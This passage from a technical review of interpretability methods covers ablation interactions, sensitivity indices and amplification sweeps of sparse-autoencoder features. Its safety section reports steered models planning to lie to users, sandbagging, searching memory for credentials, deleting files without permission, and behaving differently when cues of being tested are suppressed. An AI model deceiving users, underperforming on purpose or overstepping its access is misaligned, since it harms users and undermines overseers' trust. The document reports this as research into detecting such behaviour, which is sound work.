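Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that many of the components involved in self-repair oppose the signal all the time. Removing the signal also removes their opposition, so self-repair can happen without a spare component switching on. They studied how four language models judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. The researchers shifted these neurons in steps from their normal values to their values on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and measured the contributions of 81 later directions.

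For 68 of the 81, the contribution changed reliably with the size of the shift. Of these, 52 were counterweights, which opposed the signal less as it weakened, and 16 reinforced it. Straight lines fitted at three steps predicted two held-out steps with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. A backup that stays inactive until some threshold would not produce a straight line. The researchers chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ for other directions.

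LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked, much less than the 30% that Rushing and Nanda reported. This is probably because swapping one or two neurons between matching statements barely changes the size of the residual stream, whereas removing a whole head can change it noticeably.

One-at-a-time ablation can rank features misleadingly when one is a counterweight to another, even if the network is entirely linear. Suppose an early feature adds 1 to the score and, when it is on, a later counterweight subtracts 0.6, so the score with both on is 0.4. Removing the early feature also removes the counterweight's effect, so the score falls to 0, a change of 0.4. Removing the counterweight raises the score to 1, a change of 0.6, so ablation ranks the counterweight first. Under random masks at $p = 0.5$, the total indices reverse this ranking, with 0.87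 for the early feature and 0.27 for the counterweight. The interaction accounts for 13% of the variance.

Where the features sit in the model helps explain why the evidence is mixed. Ma and colleagues proved that features at the same layer and position do not interact if the computation after that layer is linear. But when one feature is downstream of another, removing the later one blocks a path through which the earlier one affects the output, so their effects need not add.

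### Groups of heads that matter only together

Redundancy can involve far more than a few backups, as it does for induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed the five heads with the strongest induction behaviour in each of several models. The share of the model's gain from repetition that was lost ranged from 3.6% in GPT-2 large and 4.7% in GPT-2 medium to 63.7% in the most affected model. The paper links 184 of GPT-2 large's 720 heads to induction.

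Some apparent redundancy comes from the choice of score, such as whether the model's answer flips. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models that receive an image conflicting with what they know. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing a group of 21 heads flipped some answers, and for 85.5% of those, removing any single head was not enough to flip the answer. In PaliGemma 3B, this was true of 35.3% of the flipped answers, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Single removals still moved the logit margin by 0.2 to 1.7 points. Many small additive effects can produce this pattern if an answer flips only when their total crosses a threshold.

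Papers also differ in what they call these interactions. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy, found three pairs of heads that it called synergistic because removing both heads did 1.4 to 1.7 times as much damage as the sum from removing each alone. Removing its six main heads together did only 0.17 to 0.24 times the sum, which it attributed to heads compensating for one another, but heads cannot compensate when all of them have been removed. When heads can substitute for one another, removing them together does more damage than the sum, as with the name movers and their backups. Damage below the sum suggests that the heads depend on each other or that the score has little further to fall. If the damage is measured as KL divergence, as the paper's thresholds suggest, even the results for the pairs are doubtful evidence of interaction. KL divergence grows roughly with the square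 of a small change in the logits, so two equal shifts in the same direction give twice the sum of their separate effects even if the heads don't interact.

The same caution applies to *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), which studies SAE features in a biology model. It cites an earlier test of 20 pairs of related features, in which every pair's joint effect was smaller than the sum of the two individual effects, with a median ratio of joint effect to sum of 0.74. This is evidence that the features interact, but not necessarily that they can replace each other.

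Other researchers define synergy from the heads' activity rather than from the effects of removing heads together. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) ranked heads by synergy relative to redundancy, then added noise to the weights of the top 25%. This reduced performance more than adding noise to random heads or to the most redundant ones. That would make sense if redundant heads have substitutes, but the experiment doesn't measure whether the synergistic heads' effects are additive.

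*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) found that every triple of heads measured in three small models was redundant. The calculation uses only which tokens each head attends to most, and the sample may be too small for it. Almost all the pairwise values for BERT are 6.215, the natural logarithm of the number of examples (500). The formula gives this value whenever no two examples produce the same attention pattern in either head, whether or not the heads are related. Three such heads would automatically get a negative triple value, which indicates redundancy.

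### Choosing a set of components

If effects don't add, the ten components with the largest separate effects may not have the largest effect together. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) search for the best set directly in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*. They give each component a mask between 0 and 1 that mixes its normal output with its output on an altered prompt. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together, while a growing penalty pushes them towards 0 or 1 until only the desired number of components are selected.

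Yan and colleagues compared their method with choosing the components that have the largest effects when measured separately, and with a greedy search that repeatedly adds whichever component helps most. In GPT-2 medium, on a test of gender bias, their method found sets almost as good as the greedy search's and better than the top-ranked components. It was 229 times faster than the greedy search and 1.76 times faster than measuring every component separately.

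The greedy search is an imperfect standard because it can also miss redundant pairs. Removing either one alone gains nothing, so the search selects neither. Part of the non-additivity that Yan and colleagues report may come from their bias score, which is a ratio minus 1. If two components each double the ratio, they score 1 separately and 3 together, although their effects on the logarithm of the ratio add exactly.

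Simpler methods can be enough to find a few strong heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* considers interactions unnecessary for that purpose, but modelling them helped Butler and colleagues choose which heads to keep in a pruned network. The number of components to remove may explain the difference, since each additional removal adds more possible interactions.

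### When one-at-a-time ablation is good enough

Ablating one feature at a time is a reasonable way to make a first list of influential features in a single late layer when influence is scored by a logit difference. It is more reliable if the intervention is small, such as replacing a feature's activation with its value on a prompt that differs in one word. A large measured effect can also be safely reported as the effect of removing that feature from the intact model, however strongly the features interact.

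A small measured effect is much weaker evidence, since it does not show that a feature is unimportant if later layers can compensate or other features in the same layer can do the same job. Ablation is also a poor basis for predicting the effect of combining steering directions, choosing a large set of features to remove, or stating what share of a behaviour each feature explains. Studies that cover several layers should measure joint effects from the start.

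For features in one layer, a test that takes little compute is to compare the drop when each feature is removed from the intact set with the gain when it is restored to an empty one. If only pairs interact, the mean of the two values is exactly the feature's average effect under random masks at $p = 0.5$. In the saturating example, the drop is −0.125 and the gain is 1.10, which average to the correct 0.487. A large difference shows that interactions matter, but a small one is inconclusive because both values can be zero for features that matter, as in the earlier example of a behaviour that depends on two redundant pairs. Random masks can reveal such cases.

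## Turning features up to look for unsafe behaviour

A variance-based ranking describes each feature's influence only over the range of values that the researcher tested. If every feature varied between zero and its normal value, the indices don't measure the effect of raising a feature to five times its normal strength, or of activating it on a prompt where it is normally off. An amplification sweep covers these cases by setting a feature to a series of increasing strengths and recording the model's behaviour at each one. The aim is often to find harmful behaviour that no test prompt triggers, although the model might never behave that way without the intervention.

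Widening the range of a variance-based study does not replace a sweep, because the indices average over the whole range. Suppose feature A adds its own strength to a score, while feature B adds 0.5 if its strength is above 0.98 and nothing otherwise. With both strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, B's total index is only 0.06, although at full strength B adds half as much as A. A sweep that includes full strength finds B's effect in a single run. But varying features jointly at random can reveal behaviour that needs two features at once, which a sweep of one feature at a time misses.

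### Choosing the features

Sweeping all 16,384 features of a dictionary at 7 strengths on 20 prompts would take about 2.3 million runs, so the researcher needs a shortlist. It should include features with high total indices and some that were inactive on the tested prompts, since the inactive ones might produce unfamiliar behaviour when amplified.

If a model began to misbehave after further training (fine-tuning), a researcher can compare it with the earlier version and pick the features whose activation changed most. OpenAI's interpretability researchers used this method at first. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) points out that it needs two closely related models, and that the features that change most don't necessarily cause the behaviour. For example, fine-tuning small open models on bad medical advice strengthened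 features for villains and cruelty, but many of these also grew stronger after fine-tuning on good advice.

Attribution needs only one model. The researcher takes a prompt that sometimes gets a bad reply and estimates how much each feature contributed to that reply. Let $a_t$ be the activation at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar a$ the average activation over many prompts, and $d_i$ the feature's direction. Let $L$ be the model's loss on the reply, which is lower when the reply is more probable, and $g_t$ the gradient of $L$ with respect to $a_t$. Setting the feature to its average value would raise the loss by approximately

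$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

A positive value means the feature made the reply more probable. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average this value over the prompt's tokens, subtract the average for a good reply to the same prompt, and repeat the calculation for many pairs of replies. One gradient per reply is enough to compute the value for all roughly 2 million features in their dictionary.

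Like the single gradient discussed earlier, this estimate can miss redundant features. It is also close to zero for any feature near its average level, so attribution is better suited to explaining misbehaviour the model has already shown. Dupre la Tour and Mossing consider the gradient alone more suitable for finding features that could produce a given reply if turned up.

Researchers can also choose features by label. Templeton and colleagues mostly searched with sets of prompts, keeping features that were active on every example of a concept and inactive on contrasting examples. A label found this way describes when a feature is active, which can be a poor guide to what it does. On one prompt, which they call somewhat cherry-picked, the ten features with the largest ablation effects included only three of the ten most active features, but eight of the ten with the highest attributions.

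Researchers can choose a feature by running a small trial sweep instead of relying on labels. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) looked for features that make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse harmful requests. They kept only features that were active on at least two tokens of a single refusal, which left fewer than 100. They then amplified candidates on 250 test questions and chose the feature that raised refusals most consistently.

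### Setting the strengths

The usual intervention adds a multiple $c$ of the feature's direction, rescaled to length 1, to the activation at every token. The same $c$ can be a small nudge in one model and a large shift in another, so the researcher should compare it with the typical length, or norm, of an activation at that layer. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, set the range separately for each of three models:

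| Model | Average activation norm | Largest $c$ in the main sweep | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1,577 | 1,000 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 772 | 400 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 | 10 | 0.29 |

A $c$ of 10 is more than a quarter of the average norm in Llama but less than 1% of it in Qwen.

The average norm can be misleading when norms vary greatly between tokens. Adding a roughly perpendicular shift of 0.63 times an activation's norm should increase that norm by 18%. In Qwen, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured an increase of 57%, which corresponds to a shift of about 1.2 times the activation's norm, so the typical norm must have been much smaller than the average of 1,577. Using the median norm would reduce this problem.

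Templeton and colleagues instead set features to 2 to 20 times their highest observed value. This multiple shows how far a feature is outside its natural range, but not how much the whole activation has changed, so both measures are worth reporting.

The usable range also depends on how many layers the researcher edits. When Anthropic added directions at every layer of its model Claude Mythos Preview at once, unusual outputs became noticeable above roughly 0.1 times the average norm in the middle layer. Gemma's text stayed coherent at 0.26 times the average norm when Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen edited a single layer.

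The sweep should run in both directions from zero, since turning a feature down can also produce new behaviour. A few widely spaced strengths are enough to start, and the researcher can then add more in any interval where the behaviour changes.

### Scoring behaviour and coherence separately

A sweep needs at least two kinds of prompt. Neutral prompts, such as an open question about the model's interests, show what content the feature introduces. Task prompts, such as a request for a recipe, show whether the model can still do something unrelated to the feature. To study models that act through software tools, Anthropic cut real transcripts off just before a harmful action and let the steered model continue from there.

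The results for the refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini show why one score is not enough. O'Brien and colleagues fixed the feature at 10 and at 12:

| Measure | Unsteered | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (Wild Guard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe requests refused (Wild Guard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| General knowledge questions correct (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
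| School mathematics problems correct (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The higher setting looks better on harmful requests alone, but it also reduced the model's accuracy in mathematics by more than half. Refusals did not cause this drop, since the model never refused a benchmark question.

A model that produces broken text can also appear to have lost a behaviour. Many studies use simple rules to detect broken text. The version that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested flags replies that are shorter than 20 characters, repeat a word six times in a row, or contain 21 identical characters in a row. These rules miss text that keeps repeating phrases. In one Qwen setting, the rules flagged no replies even though lexical diversity (the number of different words divided by the total number) had fallen to 35% of its normal value.

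Comparing a reply's lexical diversity with that of unsteered replies to the same prompts tested coherence better than measuring how improbable the reply is under the unsteered model. The improbability test passes repetitive text, because it is easy to predict, and fails coherent text in an unexpected style. However, lexical diversity is only comparable between replies of similar length.

The researcher also needs controls, because any large enough shift changes a model's output. The usual control adds random directions of the same length as the feature's shift. In Qwen, random directions about as large as the strongest feature intervention reduced lexical diversity to 0.65 of normal. The researcher should therefore compare a feature's effect with the range of effects from many random directions, not just with the unsteered model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing use randomly chosen SAE features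 as the control instead. This is probably a stricter test, since in Llama a real feature did far more damage than a random direction of the same length.

### Varying several strengths at once

Sweeping 50 features one at a time, at 7 strengths on 20 prompts, takes 50 × 7 × 20 = 7,000 runs. The same features form 1,225 pairs, each with 49 combinations of strengths, so testing every pair takes 1,225 × 49 × 20 = 1,200,500 runs. If zero is one of the seven strengths, many of these runs are duplicates, leaving 6,020 distinct runs for the single-feature sweep and 888,020 for the pairs.

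A Sobol design can cover combinations of features with fewer runs by treating each feature's strength as an input. The researcher draws each strength independently from the seven values and estimates the indices as before. With 1,000 rows spread over the 20 prompts, 50 features take 52,000 runs, less than a twentieth of the number needed to test all pairs.

The main difficulty is the size of the combined shift. Suppose the strengths run from −0.3 to +0.3 times the activation norm in steps of 0.1. Each feature then typically shifts the activation by 0.2 times the norm, but if the 50 directions are perpendicular, together they typically shift it by 1.4 times the norm. The text would probably become incoherent in most runs, and the indices would mainly measure which features contribute to the incoherence.

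One solution is to leave each feature at zero 94% of the time. On average, three features are then active, and the typical combined shift is about 0.37. But the estimates are less precise, because a fresh draw changes a given feature in only about 12% of rows. Another solution is to sweep all 50 features singly and put only the eight most interesting into the full design. With 1,000 rows, the full design takes another 10,000 runs. The typical combined shift is then 0.57, so the range of strengths may still need to be narrower.

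The smaller design also provides response curves without extra runs. Its two main matrices contain about 286 runs at each strength of each feature. Averaging the scores at each strength shows what a sensitivity index cannot: whether the behaviour rises steadily, peaks or reverses as that feature gets stronger while the others vary.

Behaviour and coherence need separate indices, because a feature that only breaks the text can have a high total index for harmfulness if the grader counts broken text as harmless. The features to examine first are those with a high index for behaviour and a low one for coherence.

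### A response that changes kind

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's study is the most detailed test of what a single setting can miss. They describe a sweep as a grid whose rows are interventions (one feature, several features together, or a random direction) and whose columns are strengths. Researchers usually label a feature from the texts that activate it most, then confirm the label by steering with that feature alone at one strength, which covers only one cell of the grid.

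The study began with the observation that small chat models use a narrow vocabulary when asked open questions about themselves. Qwen tends to talk about consciousness and reality, and Gemma about being an AI. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ranked SAE features by how much more active they were in such answers than in other answers, and studied the top 50 in Qwen.

One of these features was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because the answers that activated it most strongly usually began by denying thoughts or emotions. The researchers asked eight questions, such as "Are you sentient?", 12 times each at five strengths. In the table, a reply counts as intact if it repeats no five-word sequence and more than 60% of its words are distinct.

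| Strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Lexical diversity (unsteered = 1) | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Intact replies | 29.2% | 89.6% | 92.7% | 12.5% | 0% |

Turning the feature up to +500 removed Qwen's disclaimers, which should not happen if the feature simply produced them. The replies read like a philosopher reflecting on the nature of thought, and words associated with introspection rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words. The change of style is clear, but only 12 of the 96 replies were intact. Most of the others began in the new style and then repeated themselves.

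The result for Gemma is cleaner. With a similar feature turned down to −200, every reply mainly used "we" rather than "I", compared with 5.6% of unsteered replies. Lexical diversity was 0.98 of normal and 88.9% of replies were intact. The share of replies with disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%. Since every reply used "we", 61.1% contained both the new voice and a disclaimer, although Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the voice as replacing the disclaimer. Still, nobody would have expected the change of voice from the feature's label.

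Raising another Qwen feature, for human art and expression, increased the share of replies with philosophical vocabulary from 0% at the lowest strength to 98.6% at +500, with little sign of breakdown. With a feature for metaphysical questions, the share rose to 51.4% and then fell to 1.4% at +1,000. The fall probably reflects breakdown rather than another change of kind, since 88.9% of the replies at that strength were loops or nonsense.

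### Suppressing three features together

The second experiment combined three Qwen features, labelled philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimer and wonder. Suppressing any one of them at −500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. With all three suppressed at −500, the model kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with invented codes, such as a difficulty level of "Beginner (Vc. 100+)".

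Part of this difference is due to size. Adding several directions produces a larger shift than adding one, and for $k$ perpendicular directions the shift is $\sqrt{k}$ times as long. The three Qwen directions overlap slightly, so their sum is 1.91 times as long as each one, and a joint strength of −500 gives a shift of 955. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore compared it with other interventions of about the same size:

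| Intervention on Qwen | Size of shift | Replies with invented codes | Flagged as broken by simple rules | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three features | 955 | 7 of 72 | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| Philosophy feature alone | 1,000 | 1 of 90 | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| 50 random directions | 1,000 | 6 of 2,400 | 8.5% | 0.65 |
| Five sets of three unrelated features | about 950 | 0 of 360 | 8.3% to 54.2% | 0.30 to 1.17 |

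The 95% interval for the three features, 4.8% to 18.7%, lies well above the interval for random directions, whose upper end is 0.54%. The three-feature interval overlaps slightly with the interval for the single feature. On the recipe prompt alone, the counts were 4 of 12 for the three features and 2 of 400 for random directions.

These figures show that the three features cause an unusual kind of damage, but not that they cause more damage overall. Every set of unrelated features broke more replies than these three did, as judged by the simple rules. The count of invented codes is also biased towards the three-feature condition, because the detector matches capital letters in brackets and "Vc." followed by a number, a string that appears in that condition's output. The result also depends on the task. Explanations of how a car engine works became incoherent when the researchers suppressed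 any one of the three features at −1,000, or any two at −500.

Results from the other two models separate the effect of the features from the effect of the size of the change. In Llama, suppressing three features together reduced lexical diversity on unrelated tasks to 0.30 of its normal level. Suppressing one feature by about the same total amount reduced it to 0.27, and suppressing a random direction reduced it to 0.90. Suppressing real features was far more harmful than suppressing random directions, but suppressing three was no worse than suppressing one. When the researchers turned the features up instead, lexical diversity fell to 0.42 of normal for three features, 0.79 for one and 0.94 for random directions, so combining features did increase the harm.

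In Gemma, the damage appeared when the researchers turned three features up together. At a joint strength of +200, a shift of 345, simple rules flagged 58.3% of replies on unrelated tasks as broken. Random directions of the same size broke 1.7%, and one of the features alone at +200 broke none. But that feature alone at +400 broke 38.9%, so much of the gap between one feature and three is probably due to the size of the shift. Comparing joint and single steering only at equal strengths will therefore tend to overstate how strongly features interact.

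### Fifty features and no further switch

To find out how common changes of kind are, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested all 50 Qwen features at five strengths on six prompts, with eight replies per setting (12,000 in total). They set the criteria in advance. A feature qualified if words typical of its label became at least 30 percentage points less common than at their peak, while simple rules flagged under 10% of replies and the unsteered model assigned the text a probability not much lower than usual.

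One feature met the criteria, but inspection ruled it out because the model's replies were comma-separated strings of words, which the simple rules don't catch. Of the other 49 features, 38 responded steadily or not at all, and 11 broke the text.

The screen also failed to detect the disclaimer feature that had motivated it. At +500, words typical of that feature became more common instead of less, and the unsteered model assigned the text a very low probability. A follow-up analysis looked for any large change in vocabulary among settings that passed a stricter coherence check. Reviewers, told to reject doubtful cases, then examined the ten largest changes and judged all ten to be broken text. The disclaimer feature at +500 ranked second by size of change, so its text was presumably among those judged broken.

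The null result therefore doesn't show that changes of kind are rare. In Qwen, the strengths that changed the style of a reply also made the text repetitive, so there was little coherent text in which to find a new behaviour. The screen included no strengths between 0 and +500, where a coherent change might have appeared. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen don't estimate how common such changes are, and did not run the screen on Gemma or Llama, which stayed coherent over more of their range.

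### Safety findings from 2024 and 2025

Templeton and colleagues ran the best-known early safety tests on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. When they set a feature for insecure code to five times its maximum activation, the model wrote code with a security flaw that it otherwise avoided. It planned in its private notes to lie to the user when they did the same with a feature for secrecy.

Amplification could also make the model more honest. When the researchers asked the model to forget a word, it replied that it had, which is impossible for such a network. When they raised a feature for inner conflict to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and said that it could not forget it.

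These were individual examples, not measured rates. Templeton and colleagues warn against concluding from them that the model is dangerous, since amplifying a feature can force the model to do things it was trained to resist. When a feature for hatred was set to 20 times its maximum activation, the model alternated between making hateful statements and condemning itself for them.

In OpenAI research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data makes it misbehave much more widely, Dupre la Tour and Mossing studied a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. They used 35 pairs of good and bad replies to choose the 100 features whose attribution differed most between the two. They then turned each feature down in the misaligned model and up in a well-behaved one, and had GPT-5 grade the replies. More of these features changed the behaviour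 than of the 100 features whose activations differed most, and their average effect was larger. Both results also held for a second model, which endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have, using 148 pairs.

The same feature had the highest attribution in both cases. Turning it up increased misaligned replies by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature tested. The texts that activated it most were political arguments, while the replies it produced were aggressive and inflammatory. Someone labelling the feature from those texts alone would have had little reason to expect that effect. Dupre la Tour and Mossing steered with one feature at a time, so their results don't show whether other features can produce the same behaviour when this one is suppressed.

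Tests on deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, have been less conclusive. Researchers instructed Llama 3.3 70B to do badly on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then steered it with 15 features, some related to deception or to being tested. Several restored part of the lost accuracy, but so did an apparently unrelated feature for Japanese emoticons. Simply telling the model that it was in real use and not being tested was also effective.

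The emoticon result suggests that some features worked by disrupting the model's answers rather than by removing an intention to fail. Random guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so a feature that only scrambled the answers would appear to recover 22% of the lost performance. Testing random directions of matched size would have shown how much of the recovery came from disruption alone.

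### Feature steering in system cards

AI developers now report feature steering experiments in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists SAE features among the practical tools for investigating behaviour. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes more detailed experiments on early versions of the model.

In one experiment, the model lacked the credentials for a task and began searching the computer's memory for them. Anthropic varied the strength of a feature for unsafe and risky code. Turning it down made the model pursue the task by ordinary means. Turning it up also reduced the search, because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused. In some other cases, moderate amplification increased the harmful action and stronger amplification suppressed it while the text was still coherent. Testing only one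 high strength would have made such a feature look protective.

Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and disapproval of it, and that disapproval has the stronger effect at high strengths. As evidence, it notes in the card that the ten emotion directions most similar to the feature were all negative, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" the closest. But the cosine similarity between these three and the feature was only 0.13, so their directions overlap little with the feature's. The refusals are stronger evidence for the explanation.

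A second experiment examined destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Anthropic steered the model with directions for emotions and character traits, which it had found by comparing activations on contrasting texts. Directions for calm and relaxation made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Directions for frustration, paranoia and careful thinking had the opposite effect. Few people would have guessed from the label "peaceful" that the feature was risky, which is a good reason to shortlist some features that have no obvious connection to the harm.

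Anthropic also suppressed three directions related to being tested or monitored, to check whether the model behaved well only because it recognised a test. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with misuse. Deception scores rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10. Control directions, made from unrelated pairs of sentences, had smaller effects or no statistically significant effect. Even with the test-related directions suppressed, the model misbehaved less than the unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also discusses its analyses of model internals under the reliability of the alignment assessment.

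These results may not hold for later versions of a model. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during the later stages of Mythos Preview's training, so a developer that sweeps an early version needs to repeat the sweep on the version it releases.

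## Checking a ranking or a sweep before relying on it

A feature can rank highly by chance in the sampling, or because random masks put the network in states it never otherwise enters. Amplifying a feature can produce alarming behaviour that has little to do with how the model normally acts. Tests exist for most of these errors, and many require fewer runs than the study.

### Testing a ranking

The researcher should first rule out sampling error. The bootstrap resamples that give confidence intervals for the indices also give one for each feature's rank. If two features have true total indices of 0.10 and 0.08, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.02, the estimates will be in the wrong order about 24% of the time. When a ranking pools several prompts, the researcher should resample whole prompts, because even a thousand runs on five prompts give little information about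 other prompts.

Intervals can also be too narrow. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tested its 95% intervals on simulated data where the true values were known. With sparse features, the intervals contained the true value 92% to 94% of the time for ablation effects, but only 82% to 84% for a regression error. These were not bootstrap intervals, but the same kind of simulation can test those too.

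A researcher can check the code by adding a dummy feature, a variable that the masks switch on and off like any other but that has no effect on the network. If the score has no random noise, two runs that differ only in the dummy are identical, so the dummy's total index must be zero. Any other value points to an unintended difference between runs, such as random sampling without a fixed seed. When the text is sampled randomly, the dummy's index measures the noise instead, as in the earlier correction for noisy scores.

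Random features are a tougher control because changing them does change the activation. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, looked for SAE features behind wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They measured the margin between the logits of the correct answer and the strongest wrong one. Changing a selected feature at the last token of the prompt moved this margin by 0.154 on average. The selected features would have looked influential without the control, but changing a random active feature moved the margin by 0.237.

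Repeating the study with a second intervention distribution shows how much the ranking depends on the first. Using two mask probabilities, such as 0.5 and 0.9, can expose backup features, which take over when others are masked. Another check keeps the probability fixed but replaces the zeros with values from other prompts. If the ranking changes, the zeros may have created off-manifold activations. The replacement values can also have effects of their own, so it helps to check whether the masked activations have unusual norms or reconstruction errors.

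Re-estimating the top features on new prompts corrects for the bias from selecting the largest estimates. Suppose 100 features all have a true index of 0.01, estimated with a standard error of 0.01. The largest estimate will be about 0.035 on average, but the same feature's estimate on new prompts will average about 0.01. Guo, Li and Chen therefore chose features on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on 1,755 others, after deleting ten that appeared in both sets. The check should also vary the wording of the prompts. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that the direction of a feature's effect was not stable when they varied the prompt template and the order of the answers.

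The next test is to remove the top $k$ features together and compare the drop in score with the drop from removing the top $k$ chosen by methods that need fewer runs. In the three-feature example, where the score is $(A \text{ or } B) + 0.5\,C$ and $k = 2$, the total index selects A and B, and removing both lowers the score by 1. One-at-a-time ablation ranks C first and leaves A and B tied at zero. Removing C and either of them lowers the score by only 0.5. If a ranking that took more runs does no better on this test than one that took fewer, the extra runs have gained little for this purpose.

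The comparison needs stronger baselines than the zero-ablation ranking used in the masking test of GPT-2 small's layers, because that ranking did slightly worse than choosing two groups at random. Random sets should also resemble the selected ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed sets of 4 to 78 features from Gemma 2 2B and compared each set with 20 random sets of the same size that fired about as often and as strongly. On one word-classification task, removing nine selected features lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing the random sets left it at 93.6% on average. The selected sets did more damage in all 12 comparisons, although the closest result was 95.7% against 98.3%. These results show that the selected features matter, but not that a ranking requiring less computation would have missed them.

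For the last test, the researcher plants an interaction with a known answer. One way is to give a feature with a clear effect two switches and have the code remove the feature only when both are off. The model stays the same, but the study now contains a redundant pair, so turning off either switch alone must change nothing. When each switch is on half the time, its total index multiplied by the score's variance should be half of what it was for the feature with one switch. The same product for the first-order index should be a quarter of what it was. These ratios hold even if the feature interacts with others, because each switch matters only when the other is off.

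The planted pair should go through the whole procedure, including screening, since that is the step most likely to drop redundant features. The researcher can then add switches until the procedure starts to miss them, which shows how large a redundant group it can find. Each switch matters in an eighth of the states when there are four switches, and in one of 1,024 when there are eleven.

### Whether another dictionary gives the same ranking

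A ranking can pass all of these tests and still depend on the SAE. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the score and is on half the time, so it contributes 0.25 to the variance. If a wider SAE splits it into eleven near-duplicates that are all active and add 1/11 each, each contributes about 0.002, and together they contribute 0.023. A feature that adds 0.2 contributes 0.01 and outranks each of the eleven, although the model has not changed. Masking the near-duplicates as one group restores the original 0.25.

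Training an SAE again from a different random seed also changes its features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, differing only in their seeds, on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and one in that SAE was at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few features were close to that average. Many reappeared in almost all of the other SAEs, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

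The features that rarely reappeared also had less influence. Removing them raised prediction error much less than removing a quarter as many reproducible features did. The top of an influence ranking is therefore probably more reproducible than the dictionary as a whole, although Gerasimov and colleagues did not compare rankings.

The unstable features of different SAEs covered much the same subspace, so each SAE seems to learn different directions within a shared subspace. In simulated data with known features, SAEs also recovered the subspace but not the individual features. If several unstable features rank highly, treating them as a group is safer.

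Two features can have matching decoder directions and still fire on different inputs, because the encoder determines when a feature fires. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) therefore counts two features as the same only if both their encoder and decoder directions match.

The evidence on dictionary width is more encouraging. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. In SAEs with about 4,000 features, about 70% of them had a match in every larger SAE. Some broad features disappeared as the dictionary grew and returned when it grew further. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. These figures may not apply to the inner layers of a chat model, and losing even 30% of the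 features could change a top ten considerably.

The way an SAE is trained can affect whether its features seem to matter. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) ablated features that fire on only one vocabulary item, so their expected effect was clear. On the same base model, features from two families of SAEs had a causal role, while those from a third, LlamaScope, were locally redundant. The paper concludes that the activation function does not explain this difference, leaving the training recipe as the remaining candidate.

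The part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct can also influence the score. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, cites evidence that much of this part is predictable from the original activation, so it is not simply noise. Studies that hold it fixed do not compute a sensitivity index for it. One remedy is to treat it as an extra variable, keeping it in half of the runs and replacing it with the corresponding part from another prompt in the rest. If its total index is higher than any feature's, the ranking has missed the largest single influence on the score.

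### Discovery scores and causal effects

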